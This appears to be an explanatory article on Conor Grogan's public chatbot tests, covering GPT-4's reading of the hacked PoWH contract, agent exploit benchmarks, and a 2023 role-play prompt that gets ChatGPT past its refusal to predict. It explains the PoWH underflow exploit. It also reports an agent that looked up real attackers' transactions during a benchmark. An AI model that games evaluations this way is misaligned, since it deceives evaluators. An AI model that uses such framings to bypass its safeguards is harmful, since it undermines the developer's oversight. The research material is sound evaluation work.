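# Conor Grogan's public tests of ChatGPT and other chatbots, 2023 to 2025

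## Who Conor Grogan is and how he tests chatbots

Conor Grogan is an executive at Coinbase, a US cryptocurrency exchange. He posts on the social network X (Twitter until July 2023) as @jconorgrogan, often about blockchains, the shared public ledgers on which cryptocurrencies run. Since 2023 he has also posted short tests of chatbots, mainly OpenAI's ChatGPT. In March 2023 he pasted the code of a hacked Ethereum contract into GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and in April 2023 he asked ChatGPT for the odds of future events. Later posts, up to 2025, cover chatbots' descriptions of themselves and their users.

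Grogan's tests are anecdotal, meaning that their claims about a model rest on one or a few published conversations, usually screenshots. Such a test can show that a model gave a certain answer at least once, but other evidence is needed to establish how often it does so and how it produces the answer. Much of the interest of Grogan's posts comes from comparing them with the more careful tests that researchers and security firms ran on the same abilities.

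### His role at Coinbase and his work on blockchain data

Grogan's best documented blockchain research is his 2023 search for the owners of forgotten Ethereum Classic. This currency appeared in 2016, when the Ethereum blockchain split in two and everyone who held ether, Ethereum's currency, received an equal amount of Ethereum Classic. Many holders never noticed they had it. According to Blockworks' *Coinbase director finds $322K in crypto for hack victim*, Grogan found about 20 addresses with more than $250,000 each. One of them, beginning 0x475, also held EOSDAC, an obscure token given out in 2018 to people who had registered an Ethereum address. He used the amount of that token and the date it was given out to match the address to a wallet on a different blockchain, and that wallet to a $7.7 million hack in 2019. He then found the owner's name in legal filings. Grogan reported that the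 owner had no idea the money existed.

Blockworks independently confirmed that the address held 16,999 Ethereum Classic coins and noted that the owner appeared to have moved them to a new wallet. Grogan declined an interview, citing restrictions on discussing details with the media, so his own thread is the main account of his method.

In January 2025, President Trump pardoned Ross Ulbricht, founder of the darknet market Silk Road. The Block's *Coinbase exec claims to identify 430 bitcoin associated with Ross Ulbricht* (2025) describes a post from the next day in which Grogan linked about 430 bitcoin, worth some $47 million, to Ulbricht across dozens of wallets. He attached a screenshot of one address with a balance of 88.77 bitcoin. Anyone can check that balance on a blockchain explorer, a website for reading the ledger, but the ledger alone doesn't show whether the wallet belonged to Ulbricht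 because it records addresses and amounts, not names.

Two more of Grogan's claims drew press coverage in July 2025. He calculated that user error had put at least 913,111 ether, about $3.43 billion, permanently out of reach, as Richardson (2025) reported in *$3,430,000,000 in Ethereum (ETH) 'Lost Forever' Due to This Reason*. Feng, in *$3.4B in Ethereum Gone Forever*, gave a slightly lower figure and traced it to a post on GitHub, a site for sharing code and data, where others could inspect the work. The same month, Grogan suggested that a transfer of 80,000 bitcoin on July 4, worth $8.6 billion, might have been a theft, because a small test transaction in a related currency had preceded it. CryptoSlate's *Suspicion surrounds mysterious $8.6 billion Bitcoin move* quotes him calling theft a "small possibility" and his own claim "extreme speculation".

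Grogan's job title is hard to pin down because the press has used at least six versions of it. The fullest, director of product strategy and business operations, comes from the crypto news outlet Unchained (2023) in its story on the GPT-4 thread. Benzinga's *Coinbase's Conor Grogan Dumps Ethereum Contract Into OpenAI GPT-4* (2023) and ForkLog's *GPT-4 Identifies Vulnerability in Ethereum-based Smart Contract* covered the same thread and used plainer versions. Two other stories on the thread, BitPinas' *ChatGPT-4 Detects Exploits in Ethereum Smart Contracts, Ex-Coinbase Chief Reveals* and International Business Times' *OpenAI Unveils GPT-4 AI Model That Outsmarts Humans*, described him as having already left Coinbase. ForkLog's later story, *Coinbase executive identifies 430 BTC linked to Ross Ulbricht* (2025), shortened the title in another way.

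| Period | Outlet or reporter | Title given |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Unchained | Director of product strategy and business operations |
| March 2023 | Benzinga, ForkLog | Director |
| March 2023 | BitPinas, International Business Times | Former director |
| 2023 | Blockworks | Head of product business operations |
| January 2025 | The Block | Director of product strategy and business operations |
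| January 2025 | ForkLog | Director of product |
| July 2025 | CryptoSlate | Head of product |
| July 2025 | Richardson | Director |

Two stories call Grogan a "former" director, which is almost certainly a mistake. The Block gave him the same title in January 2025 as Unchained had in March 2023, and other outlets covering the GPT-4 thread described him as a current director. Both stories discuss GPT-4's exam results just before the Ethereum test, so one may have copied the other, or both may have copied a third. Grogan was most likely director of product strategy and business operations from at least March 2023 to January 2025, and most of the variants are probably shorthand for that title. "Head of product", which appears from July 2025, could mark a new post, but it could equally be looser shorthand, since Richardson still called him a director that month. Either way, he was at Coinbase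 in July 2025, the date of the latest of these reports.

### How his AI posts look and how they spread

A typical AI post by Grogan has a prompt, a screenshot of the answer and a one- or two-sentence claim. Sometimes he adds that he ran the prompt more than once. He opened his GPT-4 thread of March 14, 2023, for example, by writing that he "dumped a live Ethereum contract into GPT-4" and that the model found security flaws "in an instant", with an image attached. In later posts in the thread, he linked to the contract and disclosed that hackers had exploited it in 2018.

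The link is more useful than the screenshot because it lets a reader retrieve the same code and try it. The screenshot shows only part of one conversation, and may leave out what the user typed earlier, the account's settings, and how many attempts came before. Grogan's opening post on GPT-4 has no hedge, unlike his post on the $8.6 billion transfer. The 2018 hack, the fact that most limits the GPT-4 post's meaning, comes further down the thread.

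Grogan's posts on X spread mainly through crypto news sites, which embed them and add a few paragraphs. Unchained and ForkLog both did this with the GPT-4 thread, as did 鏈新聞's *GPT-4除了聰明還能防駭客！*, a Chinese-language story that the website of Taiwan's United Daily News then reprinted for a general audience. By March 15, a day after the post, ChainCatcher's *Coinbase executive* (2023) had summarised the thread in a short news item, and the financial site Investing.com had republished Benzinga's version.

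News outlets changed details when they reported Grogan's posts. Grogan wrote in the first person about something he had tried, but CoinGape reported that "the team" had tested GPT-4, under a subheading that credited Coinbase. International Business Times wrote that the model was "inserted in" a live contract, when Grogan had pasted the contract's text into a chat. Coverage of his blockchain posts made similar changes. The Defiant's headline, *Coinbase Traces 430 BTC Worth $47 Million to Ross Ulbricht*, credits the company with what The Block presented as one employee's claim. The GPT-4 stories all go back to a single thread by Grogan, but a reader who saw several of them, including one that named Coinbase as the tester, could easily take the test for corporate research that had been confirmed several times.

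Unchained retold the thread and also quoted people who doubted that the test was hard. Understanding their objection requires some knowledge of how the software works.

### What a language model is

A language model is a program that predicts text. In training, it processes a huge amount of writing, including web pages, books and computer code. At each point in a passage, it computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The training software then adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the actual continuation a little more probable. After many such adjustments, the model can continue almost any kind of text. Further training on conversations and human ratings turns it into a program that answers questions.

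ChatGPT uses the same mechanism to produce an answer. The model computes probabilities for the next piece of text, and the software picks a piece, usually with a degree of chance, and adds it to the text so far. This repeats until the answer is complete. ChatGPT is the product people type into, and GPT-4 is one of the models it has run on. Stories from 2023 about "ChatGPT-4" conflate the two.

Because chance plays a part, the same prompt can produce different answers when it is repeated. The model also generates every answer by the same procedure, so a remembered answer looks the same as a worked-out one.

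Every model has a training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. Later information is available to the model only if someone types it in or the chatbot can search the web. Tests based on earlier events risk contamination, which means that the answer may well be in the training data and the model can seem to reason when it is only recalling. The doubters Unchained quoted had this problem in mind. Sam Ragsdale, an engineer at the investment firm a16z, pointed out that GPT-4's account of the flaw probably drew on an article that a developer had published at the time of the hack.

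The material in that case was a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds and moves funds by its own rules, without a bank or clerk. If the rules contain an error, an attacker can often take the funds by sending the contract instructions that it accepts. Anyone can read the code of many such contracts, which makes them convenient for testing a chatbot but also makes it more likely that the contracts, or discussions of them, were in the model's training data.

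Long contracts can also exceed a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. FlowingData (2025) gives an example from a *New York Times* story about a woman in a romance with ChatGPT. Her window held around 30,000 words, or about a week of conversation, after which the next version of her companion kept the broad outline of the relationship but lost the details. Grogan met the same limit in March 2023 when he also tried the contract of Euler, a lending service on Ethereum, which ChainCatcher noted was too long for GPT-4 to process. The limit skews this kind of testing toward short contracts and may exclude the large systems that hold much of the money.

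### Three questions to ask of a screenshot

The quickest way to check whether the model could have seen the answer in training is to compare dates. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, when the hack of Grogan's contract had been public for five years. A stronger check is to change the test by renaming parts of the program, moving the error, or writing a new contract that has never been online. If the model then does far worse, it was relying heavily on recall. A recalled answer can still be correct, and a tool that recognises old mistakes is useful because programmers repeat them. But recall makes success on a famous case weak evidence that the model can find flaws in an unfamiliar contract before thieves do, which is the purpose of an audit.

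A single screenshot doesn't show whether a result recurs when someone repeats or rewords the prompt. If a model gives a striking answer in only one run out of ten, a user who tries ten times has about a 65 percent chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and a user who tries twenty times has about an 88 percent chance. A screenshot of that answer would look the same if the model gave it every time. Similarly, if thousands of users try odd prompts and post only what surprises them, the posts that circulate will overstate how often models do surprising things, even if each user is honest.

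In March 2023, Luna Tong of the security firm Zellic also had a tweet in circulation that showed ChatGPT finding a flaw in a smart contract. In *Can ChatGPT Audit Smart Contracts?*, Tong calls such tweets, including that one, "cherry-picked" and reports that GPT-4 could not reliably detect even surface-level critical bugs. Repeating a prompt is an easy way to guard against cherry-picking, but it takes more runs than people tend to expect. A model that fails about a quarter of the time would still succeed in all ten runs in roughly one of every twenty sets of ten. Rewording the prompt also matters because a leading question can supply part of the answer, as when asking what is wrong with a piece of code implies that something is.

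Grogan's posts vary in how easily others can check them against something outside the chat. His blockchain posts do fairly well, because the ledger is public and Blockworks could look up the balance itself. His chatbot posts are more mixed. If a chatbot claims to have found a flaw in a contract, one can in principle run the code and see whether the attack works, and in this instance there was also a real theft to compare it with. Odds on a future event are much harder to check. If a chatbot puts an event at 20 percent and it happens, that alone doesn't make the forecast wrong, and only a large set of forecasts can show whether events rated at 20 percent happen about a fifth of the time. A chatbot's statements about its own instructions or inner workings are the hardest to check, because often only the developer holds the record that would confirm them, and asking the chatbot again just produces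 more output from the same source.

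## March 2023: GPT-4 reads a hacked Ethereum contract

Grogan posted his GPT-4 test on March 14, 2023, the day OpenAI released the model. The contract was "live", meaning it was still on the Ethereum blockchain. According to his first post, GPT-4 found flaws, pointed to the parts of the contract that an attacker could use, and "verified a specific way I could exploit the contract". The screenshots, as quoted by Coinlive (2023), also included the conclusion that nobody should use the contract because it "contains critical vulnerabilities and is based on an illegal scheme".

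"Verified" is probably too strong. Security researchers verify an attack by running it against a copy of the contract and checking that the money moves. ChatGPT couldn't run code at the time, so GPT-4 could only describe an attack and state that it would work. The evidence for its answer came from Unchained, which judged the attack GPT-4 outlined to be in line with the 2018 hack.

Grogan also tried the Euler contract, which would have been a better test but was too long for GPT-4. Euler lost $197 million that same month to a flaw in the contract. *Evaluation of ChatGPT's Smart Contract Auditing Capabilities Based on Chain of Thought* (Du and Tang, 2024) cites the theft to show why contracts need thorough audits. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, so it could hardly have included an account of the theft, and the model would have had to find the flaw in the code.

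After testing GPT-4 on the contract that did fit, Grogan wrote that AI would eventually make smart contracts safer and easier to build. He considered safety and difficulty of building two of the biggest obstacles to mass adoption. ForkLog reported this alongside a December 2022 test in which Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin tried ChatGPT and concluded that AI would not replace programmers in the near future.

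### Proof of Weak Hands Coin and its flaw

The contract ran Proof of Weak Hands Coin, or PoWH, which its promoters advertised as a "self-sustaining ponzi scheme". SolidityScan's *Integer Overflow and Underflow in Smart Contracts* traces it to a group on the message board 4chan. Holders received dividends in proportion to the coins they held. The scheme took in more than $1 million within three days of its launch in January 2018, according to Unchained, and hackers then stole 866 ether, worth about $800,000.

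They could do so because of the way the contract stored balances. It kept each one as an unsigned 256-bit integer, which is a whole number with no minus sign, written in 256 binary digits. Such a number can take any value from 0 to 2²⁵⁶ − 1. An 8-bit number works the same way on a smaller scale, with values from 0 to 255. Adding 1 to 255 gives 0, as when a car's odometer rolls over, and subtracting 1 from 0 gives 255. Programmers often call the second case underflow, but both are forms of integer overflow. In a 256-bit balance, the same subtraction gives

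0 − 1 → 2²⁵⁶ − 1 ≈ 1.16 × 10⁷⁷

because the machine keeps only the remainder after dividing by 2²⁵⁶, and −1 leaves the same remainder as 2²⁵⁶ − 1.

PoWH let a coin owner authorise a second account to move their coins. If the second account sent the coins back to the contract, the contract treated this as a sale. It checked that the owner had enough coins, but then subtracted them from the second account. If that account was empty, selling one coin changed its balance from 0 to 2²⁵⁶ − 1. Since dividends depended on the balance, the account then had a claim to practically all the ether in the contract.

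The contract charged the wrong account and did not check whether its arithmetic went out of range. Correcting either mistake would have prevented the theft. Since version 0.8.0, Solidity, the main programming language for Ethereum contracts, has by default cancelled any transaction whose arithmetic goes out of range. Contracts written in earlier versions do not have this check by default.

According to Unchained's paraphrase, GPT-4 said the overflow would occur if someone entered an amount greater than the total supply of coins. GPT-4 identified the right type of error but gave a different trigger from the one used in the theft, which needed only one coin and an empty account. The missing range check is easier to spot than the charge to the wrong account, because a reader can look for it at every subtraction. To notice the wrong account, a reader has to follow an instruction through three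 functions. The paraphrase doesn't show whether GPT-4 did that.

### Whether GPT-4 already knew the answer

The public record offers plenty of support for Sam Ragsdale's objection that GPT-4 was probably drawing on a developer's article about the hack. Within hours of the theft, a blogger called bitburner reported in *Proof of Weak Hands (PoWH) Coin hacked, 866 eth stolen* that most people blamed integer overflow. By June 2018, the bug was a class exercise. samsclass.info's *Hacking an Ethereum Smart Contract* links to the full code, explains the faulty line, and cites a post on how $800,000 "evaporated" overnight. That post is probably the article Ragsdale had in mind. All of this was online more than three years before GPT-4's training data ended.

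A user called TwoBags replied to Grogan that GPT-4 might therefore do worse on a contract it had never seen. Coinlive thought GPT-4's ability to read contracts could be useful for audits either way.

OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's training data, so nobody outside the company can check whether it included an explanation of the hack. The answer contains a small hint of recall, because GPT-4 gave an oversized input as the cause, as did bitburner's hurried report, according to which the attackers entered the largest possible integer. But an oversized input is also the textbook cause of an overflow, so a model could easily have reached the same explanation from general knowledge.

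Even if Ragsdale is right, the thread shows that GPT-4, on the day of its release, could match about 300 lines of raw code to the right type of flaw and explain the problem in plain English. That ability is more modest than it may appear, because the main contract in the code is named PonziTokenV3. An internet search for that name might have turned up the hack, and the name alone could explain the verdict about an illegal scheme.

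### More careful tests of GPT-4

Testers can avoid the problem of recall by giving the model a contract they wrote themselves, as Tong did at Zellic. Tong's example was a small vault, a contract that takes deposits and issues credit tokens, which depositors later exchange for their money. Its payout function is two lines long and never checks that the tokens are genuine. Tong compares this to a central bank paying out real money for forged dollars.

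GPT-4 missed the flaw in all ten trials. In one, it picked out the right function but reported a different, unimportant problem there. Tong also tried pasting in one function at a time and telling the model to treat an attacker's inputs as potentially malicious, but that didn't help. The sample is small, as Tong concedes, so GPT-4 might still catch this flaw now and then, but catching such a basic error only occasionally wouldn't make it much use as an auditor.

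Wakabayashi, Wegener and colleagues at OpenZeppelin, another security firm, came closer to measuring the effect of the training cutoff. They gave GPT-4 the 28 levels of Ethernaut, a game in which the player has to break a contract at each level. GPT-4 solved 19 of the 23 levels released before September 2021, but only one of the five released later. If its eight failures were distributed at random, the chance of four or more being among the five newest levels would be about 1.5 percent. Wakabayashi and colleagues think GPT-4 probably did better on the older levels because their published solutions were in its training data. The newer levels may also be harder, and a comparison this small can't separate the two effects.

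The score on the older levels also somewhat overstates GPT-4's ability, because it solved two of them only after follow-up questions from someone who knew where to look. One of the two took a third question, which named the part of the contract to change. Even large hints failed on other levels, including one where the player has to buy a shop's goods for less than the asking price, which GPT-4 insisted was impossible. Wakabayashi told Blockworks, in *OpenAI’s GPT-4 Shows Limited Success in ID’ing Smart Contract Vulnerabilities*, that there wasn't "reliable reasoning" behind the answers and that the model had made up flaws that don't exist.

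Made-up flaws waste time because someone has to check every warning. Two research papers measured both made-up and missed flaws using recall, the share of real flaws that a tool reports, and precision, the share of its reports that are real. Chen, Su and colleagues (2023), in *When ChatGPT Meets Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection*, asked GPT-4 about nine types of flaw in 142 contracts. Recall was 88.2 percent but precision was only 22.6 percent, so more than three in four warnings were false. Du and Tang ran GPT-4 on 35 contracts containing 732 deliberately inserted flaws and found the opposite pattern, with precision of 96.6 percent and recall of 37.8 percent.

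Much of this difference probably comes from how many flaws the contracts contained. Each contract in Chen and colleagues' set is labeled with one type of flaw, so the right answer to most of the nine questions is no, and a model that tends to answer yes will raise many false alarms. Du and Tang's contracts have about 21 flaws each, so almost any warning will match a real flaw, but a model that stops after the first few will miss most of them. A contract that a competent developer sends for audit is likely to have few serious flaws, so the false alarms in Chen and colleagues' results are more relevant to such audits than the missed flaws in Du and Tang's.

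Chen and colleagues also ran the same prompt five times on 50 of the contracts, and ChatGPT gave fully consistent results on only 29. For the other 21, a screenshot's contents would have depended on which run the user posted. Compared with 14 conventional analysis tools, ChatGPT did slightly better on four types of flaw and worse on three.

Neither paper rules out contamination, since both test sets were public before the models' training data ended. GPT-4 may therefore have been less capable than these scores suggest. On the other hand, Zellic, OpenZeppelin and Salus Security, where Du and Tang worked, all had a commercial interest in audits, which gave them some reason to find that a chatbot couldn't replace an auditor. But Tong printed the whole contract and anyone can play Ethernaut, so those results were easy to check. Chen and colleagues, who work at universities, also found GPT-4 unreliable.

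### What newer models can do

These results are weak evidence about current systems. Researchers now mostly test agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them run commands, look at the results and try again. An agent can do what Grogan's word "verified" implied by writing an attack, running it on a private copy of the blockchain and checking whether the money moves.

Xiao, Killian and colleagues used this check in SCONE-bench, which they built in a project with the AI company Anthropic. It consists of 405 contracts that real attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. The agent has an hour for each contract and succeeds only if it increases its simulated money by a set margin. Ten models, with eight tries per contract, together broke 207 of them. Counting the best of eight tries, which would be cherry-picking in a screenshot, is reasonable here because a program checks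 the result and a real thief needs only one attack that works.

To control for contamination, Xiao and colleagues looked separately at contracts that attackers exploited after the models' training cutoffs. There were 34, according to CyberInsider, and Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19, or 56 percent. All ten models together exploited 51 percent of the full set, so there was no sign of the sharp drop that OpenZeppelin had seen with GPT-4. The $4.6 million in simulated takings is a less reliable measure, because two contracts account for 92 percent of it.

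Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that some contamination might remain even in the later contracts, since news of a hack spreads quickly. They therefore ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. Both agents found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in simulated takings, and the GPT-5 run cost $3,476. Four days after one of the flaws was found, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000. Ragsdale's objection doesn't apply to these two flaws, since the agents apparently had no published explanation to recall. But these results don't show how many flaws the agents missed in the other contracts.

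The closest thing to a clean repeat of Grogan's test came in May 2026. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) tested recent Anthropic models on 12 exploits reported after January 1, 2026, which was after all the models' training cutoffs. One target was Truebit, which lost about 8,535 ether on January 8. QuillAudits' *Truebit's $26M Hack* (2026) traces the loss to an integer overflow in an old contract, the same type of error as in PoWH. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release, broke all 12 contracts. Claude Opus 4.7 also broke Truebit, but most of the models tested did not, even with eight tries each.

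Answers can also leak during the test itself. In *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?*, researchers at a16z crypto, where Ragsdale had worked, gave a GPT-5.4 agent 20 past cases of price manipulation, in which an attacker briefly distorts a price that a contract relies on. The agent produced a profitable attack in 10 cases, but the researchers then found it had been looking up the real attackers' transactions. MPost's *When AI Agent Finds The Bug But Can’t Break The System* reports that the score fell to 2 of 20 once they closed the leak. It rose to 70 percent when the agent was given written guidance, but the researchers had derived that guidance from the same 20 cases, so the higher score is weak evidence of how the agent would do on new cases.

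Whenever the a16z agent failed, it had still identified the flaw, but the researchers had told it which contract to examine and what type of flaw to look for. Results from EVMbench show that finding flaws is much harder without that help. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes this benchmark, developed with the crypto investment firm Paradigm, as a set of 117 serious flaws from 40 audits. The benchmark scores agents separately on finding, repairing and exploiting flaws. At launch, when the set had 120 flaws, the best scores were 45.6 percent for finding, 41.5 percent for repairing and 72 percent for exploiting, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*. Hints about a flaw's location raised the repair success rate from 39 to 94 percent.

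EVMbench is weaker evidence against recall than SCONE-bench is. OpenAI describes the flaws it tests as historical and publicly documented, although Yukseloglu (2026) writes in *EVMbench*, for Paradigm, that some tasks come from unreleased contracts. OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed the set and found at least four supposedly severe flaws that no one could exploit in practice. Neither problem easily explains why the exploit score rose from 33.3 percent with GPT-5 to 71.0 percent with GPT-5.3-Codex, released about six months later.

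Grogan's prediction that AI will make contracts safer depends mainly on AI finding and repairing flaws, the tasks with the lowest EVMbench scores. Attackers have an advantage because they need only one flaw, while developers have to find them all. Developers should preferably do so before launch, since a contract is difficult or impossible to change afterwards. But they can run the same agents before attackers do, and cost is no longer much of an obstacle. A GPT-5 run cost $1.22 on average in Xiao and colleagues' search of new contracts.

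## April 2023: ChatGPT gives odds on the future

On April 30, 2023, almost seven weeks after the Ethereum thread, Grogan announced on Twitter that he had found a "jailbreak" for ChatGPT, a prompt that gets a chatbot to do something its developer trained it to avoid. ChatGPT usually deflected questions about the future. When asked whether Bitcoin would hit $100,000 in 2030, it replied that it couldn't predict the future with complete accuracy (Notariya, 2023, *This ChatGPT Prompt Predicts the Future for Any Topic, Says Coinbase Director*). With Grogan's prompt, it gave a percentage. This is an elicited probability, a number that a model gives when asked how likely an event is.

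In his announcement, which Today in the Markets quotes in full, Grogan claimed that the prompt "predicts the future for ANY topic" and might help researchers find bias in AI systems. These two uses need different evidence. A forecast has to be accurate, but a measure of bias can be useful without being accurate, as long as it doesn't change much when someone rewords the question.

### The prompt and its odds

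In his prompt, Grogan told ChatGPT to act as a trader setting prices in an imaginary betting market. Each statement's price, from 1 to 99 cents, stood for its probability in percent. An all-knowing judge in the far future would supposedly rule on every statement, reward good prices and punish prices distorted by bias. Grogan published the whole prompt, so anyone could repeat the test, and in November 2023 he turned the prompt into a custom version of ChatGPT.

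ChatGPT also had to rate its confidence by estimating how many of 100 fresh repeats of the prompt would give a probability within five points of the first. "Medium confidence" meant 76 to 85 of them. When Notariya tried the prompt, ChatGPT gave Bitcoin a 65 percent chance of hitting $100,000 in 2030, with medium confidence. That rating only concerned how often ChatGPT would give a similar answer, though many readers would take it as a judgement about Bitcoin.

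Grogan's own screenshots contained these odds, as Today in the Markets reported:

| Statement | Probability |
|---|---|
| Bitcoin falls by more than 99.99 percent by 2035 | 15% |
| Ether falls to near zero by 2035 | 20% |
| Litecoin falls to near zero by 2035 | 35% |
| Dogecoin falls to near zero by 2035 | 45% |
| Aliens have visited Earth and the government is covering it up | 10% |

Grogan concluded that the model was "generally a big fan of Bitcoin" and more skeptical of altcoins (cryptocurrencies other than Bitcoin). The table supports the comparison better than the phrase "big fan", since a 15 percent chance of losing practically everything is a serious risk for an investor. The models' training data predated the 2022 crash in cryptocurrency prices, so the odds probably didn't reflect it.

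The press mostly reported the numbers correctly but sometimes changed what they meant. Kitco News (2023) recast the 15 percent chance of failure in its headline as an 85 percent chance that Bitcoin would survive past 2035. Bitcoin was trading at $28,488 at the time, according to Benzinga (2023), so a fall of 99.99 percent would leave it worth less than $3, and a Bitcoin worth $10 would still count as having survived. AtoZ Markets' *Coinbase exec ‘jailbreaks’ ChatGPT to gets odds of crypto price scenarios* put the possible collapse of Litecoin and Dogecoin "around two years" away, although 2035 was 12 years away.

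### A hundred runs of one prompt

Grogan's best evidence was that he had run the prompt 100 times on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, wiping the chatbot's memory each time, and got "very consistent numbers". In the complete tweet, reproduced in Kitco News, he put the standard deviation (how far answers typically lie from their average) at "<10% in most cases" and called the answers "directionally" extremely consistent. Benzinga's copy of the tweet stops just before the figure, probably because the website's software mistook the less-than sign for the start of an HTML tag.

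A hundred runs is far more than most people do before posting a screenshot, but Grogan described the runs differently on GitHub. In *JamesGPT*, which he posted there as jconorgrogan (2023), he mentioned 100 runs of one "fairly contentious" prompt on GPT-4 alone. He didn't identify the prompt or list the answers there, so it isn't clear how many statements he tested 100 times or whether they included the cryptocurrency odds.

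The meaning of "10%" is also unclear. If it means a tenth of the answer, a typical answer for Bitcoin would be between 13.5 and 16.5 percent. If it means ten percentage points, the range would be 5 to 25 percent, which is wide enough to affect the ranking. If the answers for Bitcoin and Ether varied independently around 15 and 20 percent, each with a standard deviation of ten points, Bitcoin would come out as the riskier coin in more than a third of runs. Dogecoin, at 45 percent, would still almost always look riskier than Bitcoin, so Grogan's claim about direction could hold for large gaps.

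A Twitter user quoted by Notariya called the cryptocurrency odds "very inconsistent" after getting answers from 10 to 50 percent in ten tries. A range of 40 points in ten tries is typical of a standard deviation of about 13 points, which is not far above Grogan's limit, so he and the user may have seen similar behavior and described it differently.

Some outlets went further than Grogan did. Financial Watch changed "very consistent" to "always gave me the same numbers", and AtoZ Markets wrote that he had tested the prompt "to confirm its accuracy". Repeating a prompt can't do that, as an invented example shows. A chatbot answers two questions about a made-up coin, five times each:

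| Question | Answers (percent) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Will the coin collapse by 2035? | 14, 15, 15, 15, 16 | 15 |
| Will the coin reach 2035 without collapsing? | 59, 60, 60, 60, 61 | 60 |

Both sets of answers have a standard deviation below one point, but the second implies a 40 percent chance of collapse. The chatbot's estimate therefore depends on how the question is worded, which someone who asked only the first question would not discover.

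To see the problem with accuracy, suppose the chatbot gives 15 percent to each of 20 made-up coins, repeats that answer every time, and nine of the coins collapse. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(p − o)²

A lower score is better, and answering 50 percent every time scores 0.25. The chatbot's forecasts are perfectly consistent but score worse, at (9 × 0.85² + 11 × 0.15²) / 20, or about 0.34.

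Real models can also be consistent without agreeing with experts. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compared models' answers to cybersecurity surveys with those of human professionals. Each model's answers were stable from run to run but matched the professionals' only weakly, and different models often disagreed. The experts could be wrong too, but models that disagree can't all be right, even if each one is consistent.

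### Forced answers and changed wording

Grogan acknowledged on GitHub that small changes to the prompt shifted the odds slightly. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that such changes can have a large effect. They used the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire with 62 statements on politics and society and no neutral option. When the prompt didn't require a choice, three of the four GPT models they tested never picked an option. In a sample of 100 such replies from all ten models, 63 percent contained arguments for both sides. Prompts that required a choice, some of which included a warning that the user would otherwise lose their job, made GPT-3.5 pick an option at least 80 percent of the time.

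Röttger and colleagues therefore doubt that a forced answer reveals a hidden opinion, because a model that argues for both sides has already given an answer. The same doubt applies to Grogan's prompt. ChatGPT may already have had a probability that it usually refused to give, or the prompt may have led it to produce one that played no part in its other answers.

They then asked each question in ten slightly different ways, for example by replacing "opinion" with "view". GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements. The setting that controls randomness in the model's answers was at zero, so a check like Grogan's 100 runs, repeating one wording, would have produced practically the same answer every time and missed these contradictions.

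Grogan's claim about direction is more plausible. GPT-3.5's overall score was economically left and libertarian under all ten wordings, although its exact position varied widely. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work that found that models leaned the same way across different questionnaires. A broad preference for Bitcoin over Dogecoin could be equally robust, but Grogan would have had to vary the wording to show it.

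Wording alone may matter less than Röttger and colleagues' results suggest. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of open models and measured how often an answer matched the model's most common answer to the same question. On questions about opinions and values, answers matched 89 percent of the time across paraphrases but only 33 percent of the time when the order of the options changed. Grogan's prompt had no options to reorder, so the paraphrase result is more relevant. But a model choosing a percentage can vary its answer in many more ways than one choosing between "agree" and "disagree".

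Forecasts can also change with the wording. In September 2024, *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) presented a GPT-4o bot and claimed that it performed better than experienced human forecasters. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten reported asking the bot about that year's US presidential election and getting a 53 percent chance that Donald Trump would win and a 65 percent chance that Kamala Harris would, a total of 118 percent. A reworded question about Harris gave 55 percent. Part of the problem seems to have been that the bot's answer on Trump drew on material about a race against Joe Biden. Repeating the question might not have exposed this.

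Grogan described his method as "revealed preference", an economists' term for working out what people want from what they choose instead of what they say. But ChatGPT only stated prices in an imaginary market and didn't choose anything. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, came closer to testing revealed preference. They asked seven models for probabilities on open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, then had the models place hypothetical bets at the site's odds. No model bet in line with its own probabilities more than 79 percent of the time, and the GPT models often bet against theirs more than half the time.

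The bets themselves were fairly consistent, even when Pal and colleagues changed the goal the models were betting to achieve. Someone who saw only the bets could have concluded that the models had stable beliefs, as Grogan did from the stated odds. More capable models may be more coherent. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) found that larger models updated their probabilities more correctly when given new evidence, although the study tested models without the later training that turns them into chatbots.

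### How well models forecast

Making a model give a number is normal in forecasting research. The prompts in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) require the model to give a probability under all circumstances, and to fall back on the base rate (how often such events usually happen) if it can't answer. Researchers can then compare the number with what happened. Sempere had also tried this before Grogan. In *Straightforwardly eliciting probabilities from GPT-3* (February 2023), he drew probabilities from an older model, but he stopped refining the method because the results were "quite mediocre".

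Researchers can check a model's forecasts without waiting by asking about events that happened after its training cutoff. Pham Hoang Van and Scott Cunningham of Baylor University asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about events in 2022, framing their prompts to get past ChatGPT's reluctance to predict. DailyAI described the results as surprisingly accurate. Grogan could have tested his prompt the same way on hundreds of questions with known answers.

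Some newer tests give models much more information than Grogan did. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) describes Prophet Arena, which asks models for the probabilities of upcoming events. Its prompt includes summaries of relevant sources and current data from a prediction market, where people bet real money on events. Some of a model's accuracy may therefore come from the market data. ChatGPT had only its training data and Grogan's prompt, and it was forecasting 12 years ahead.

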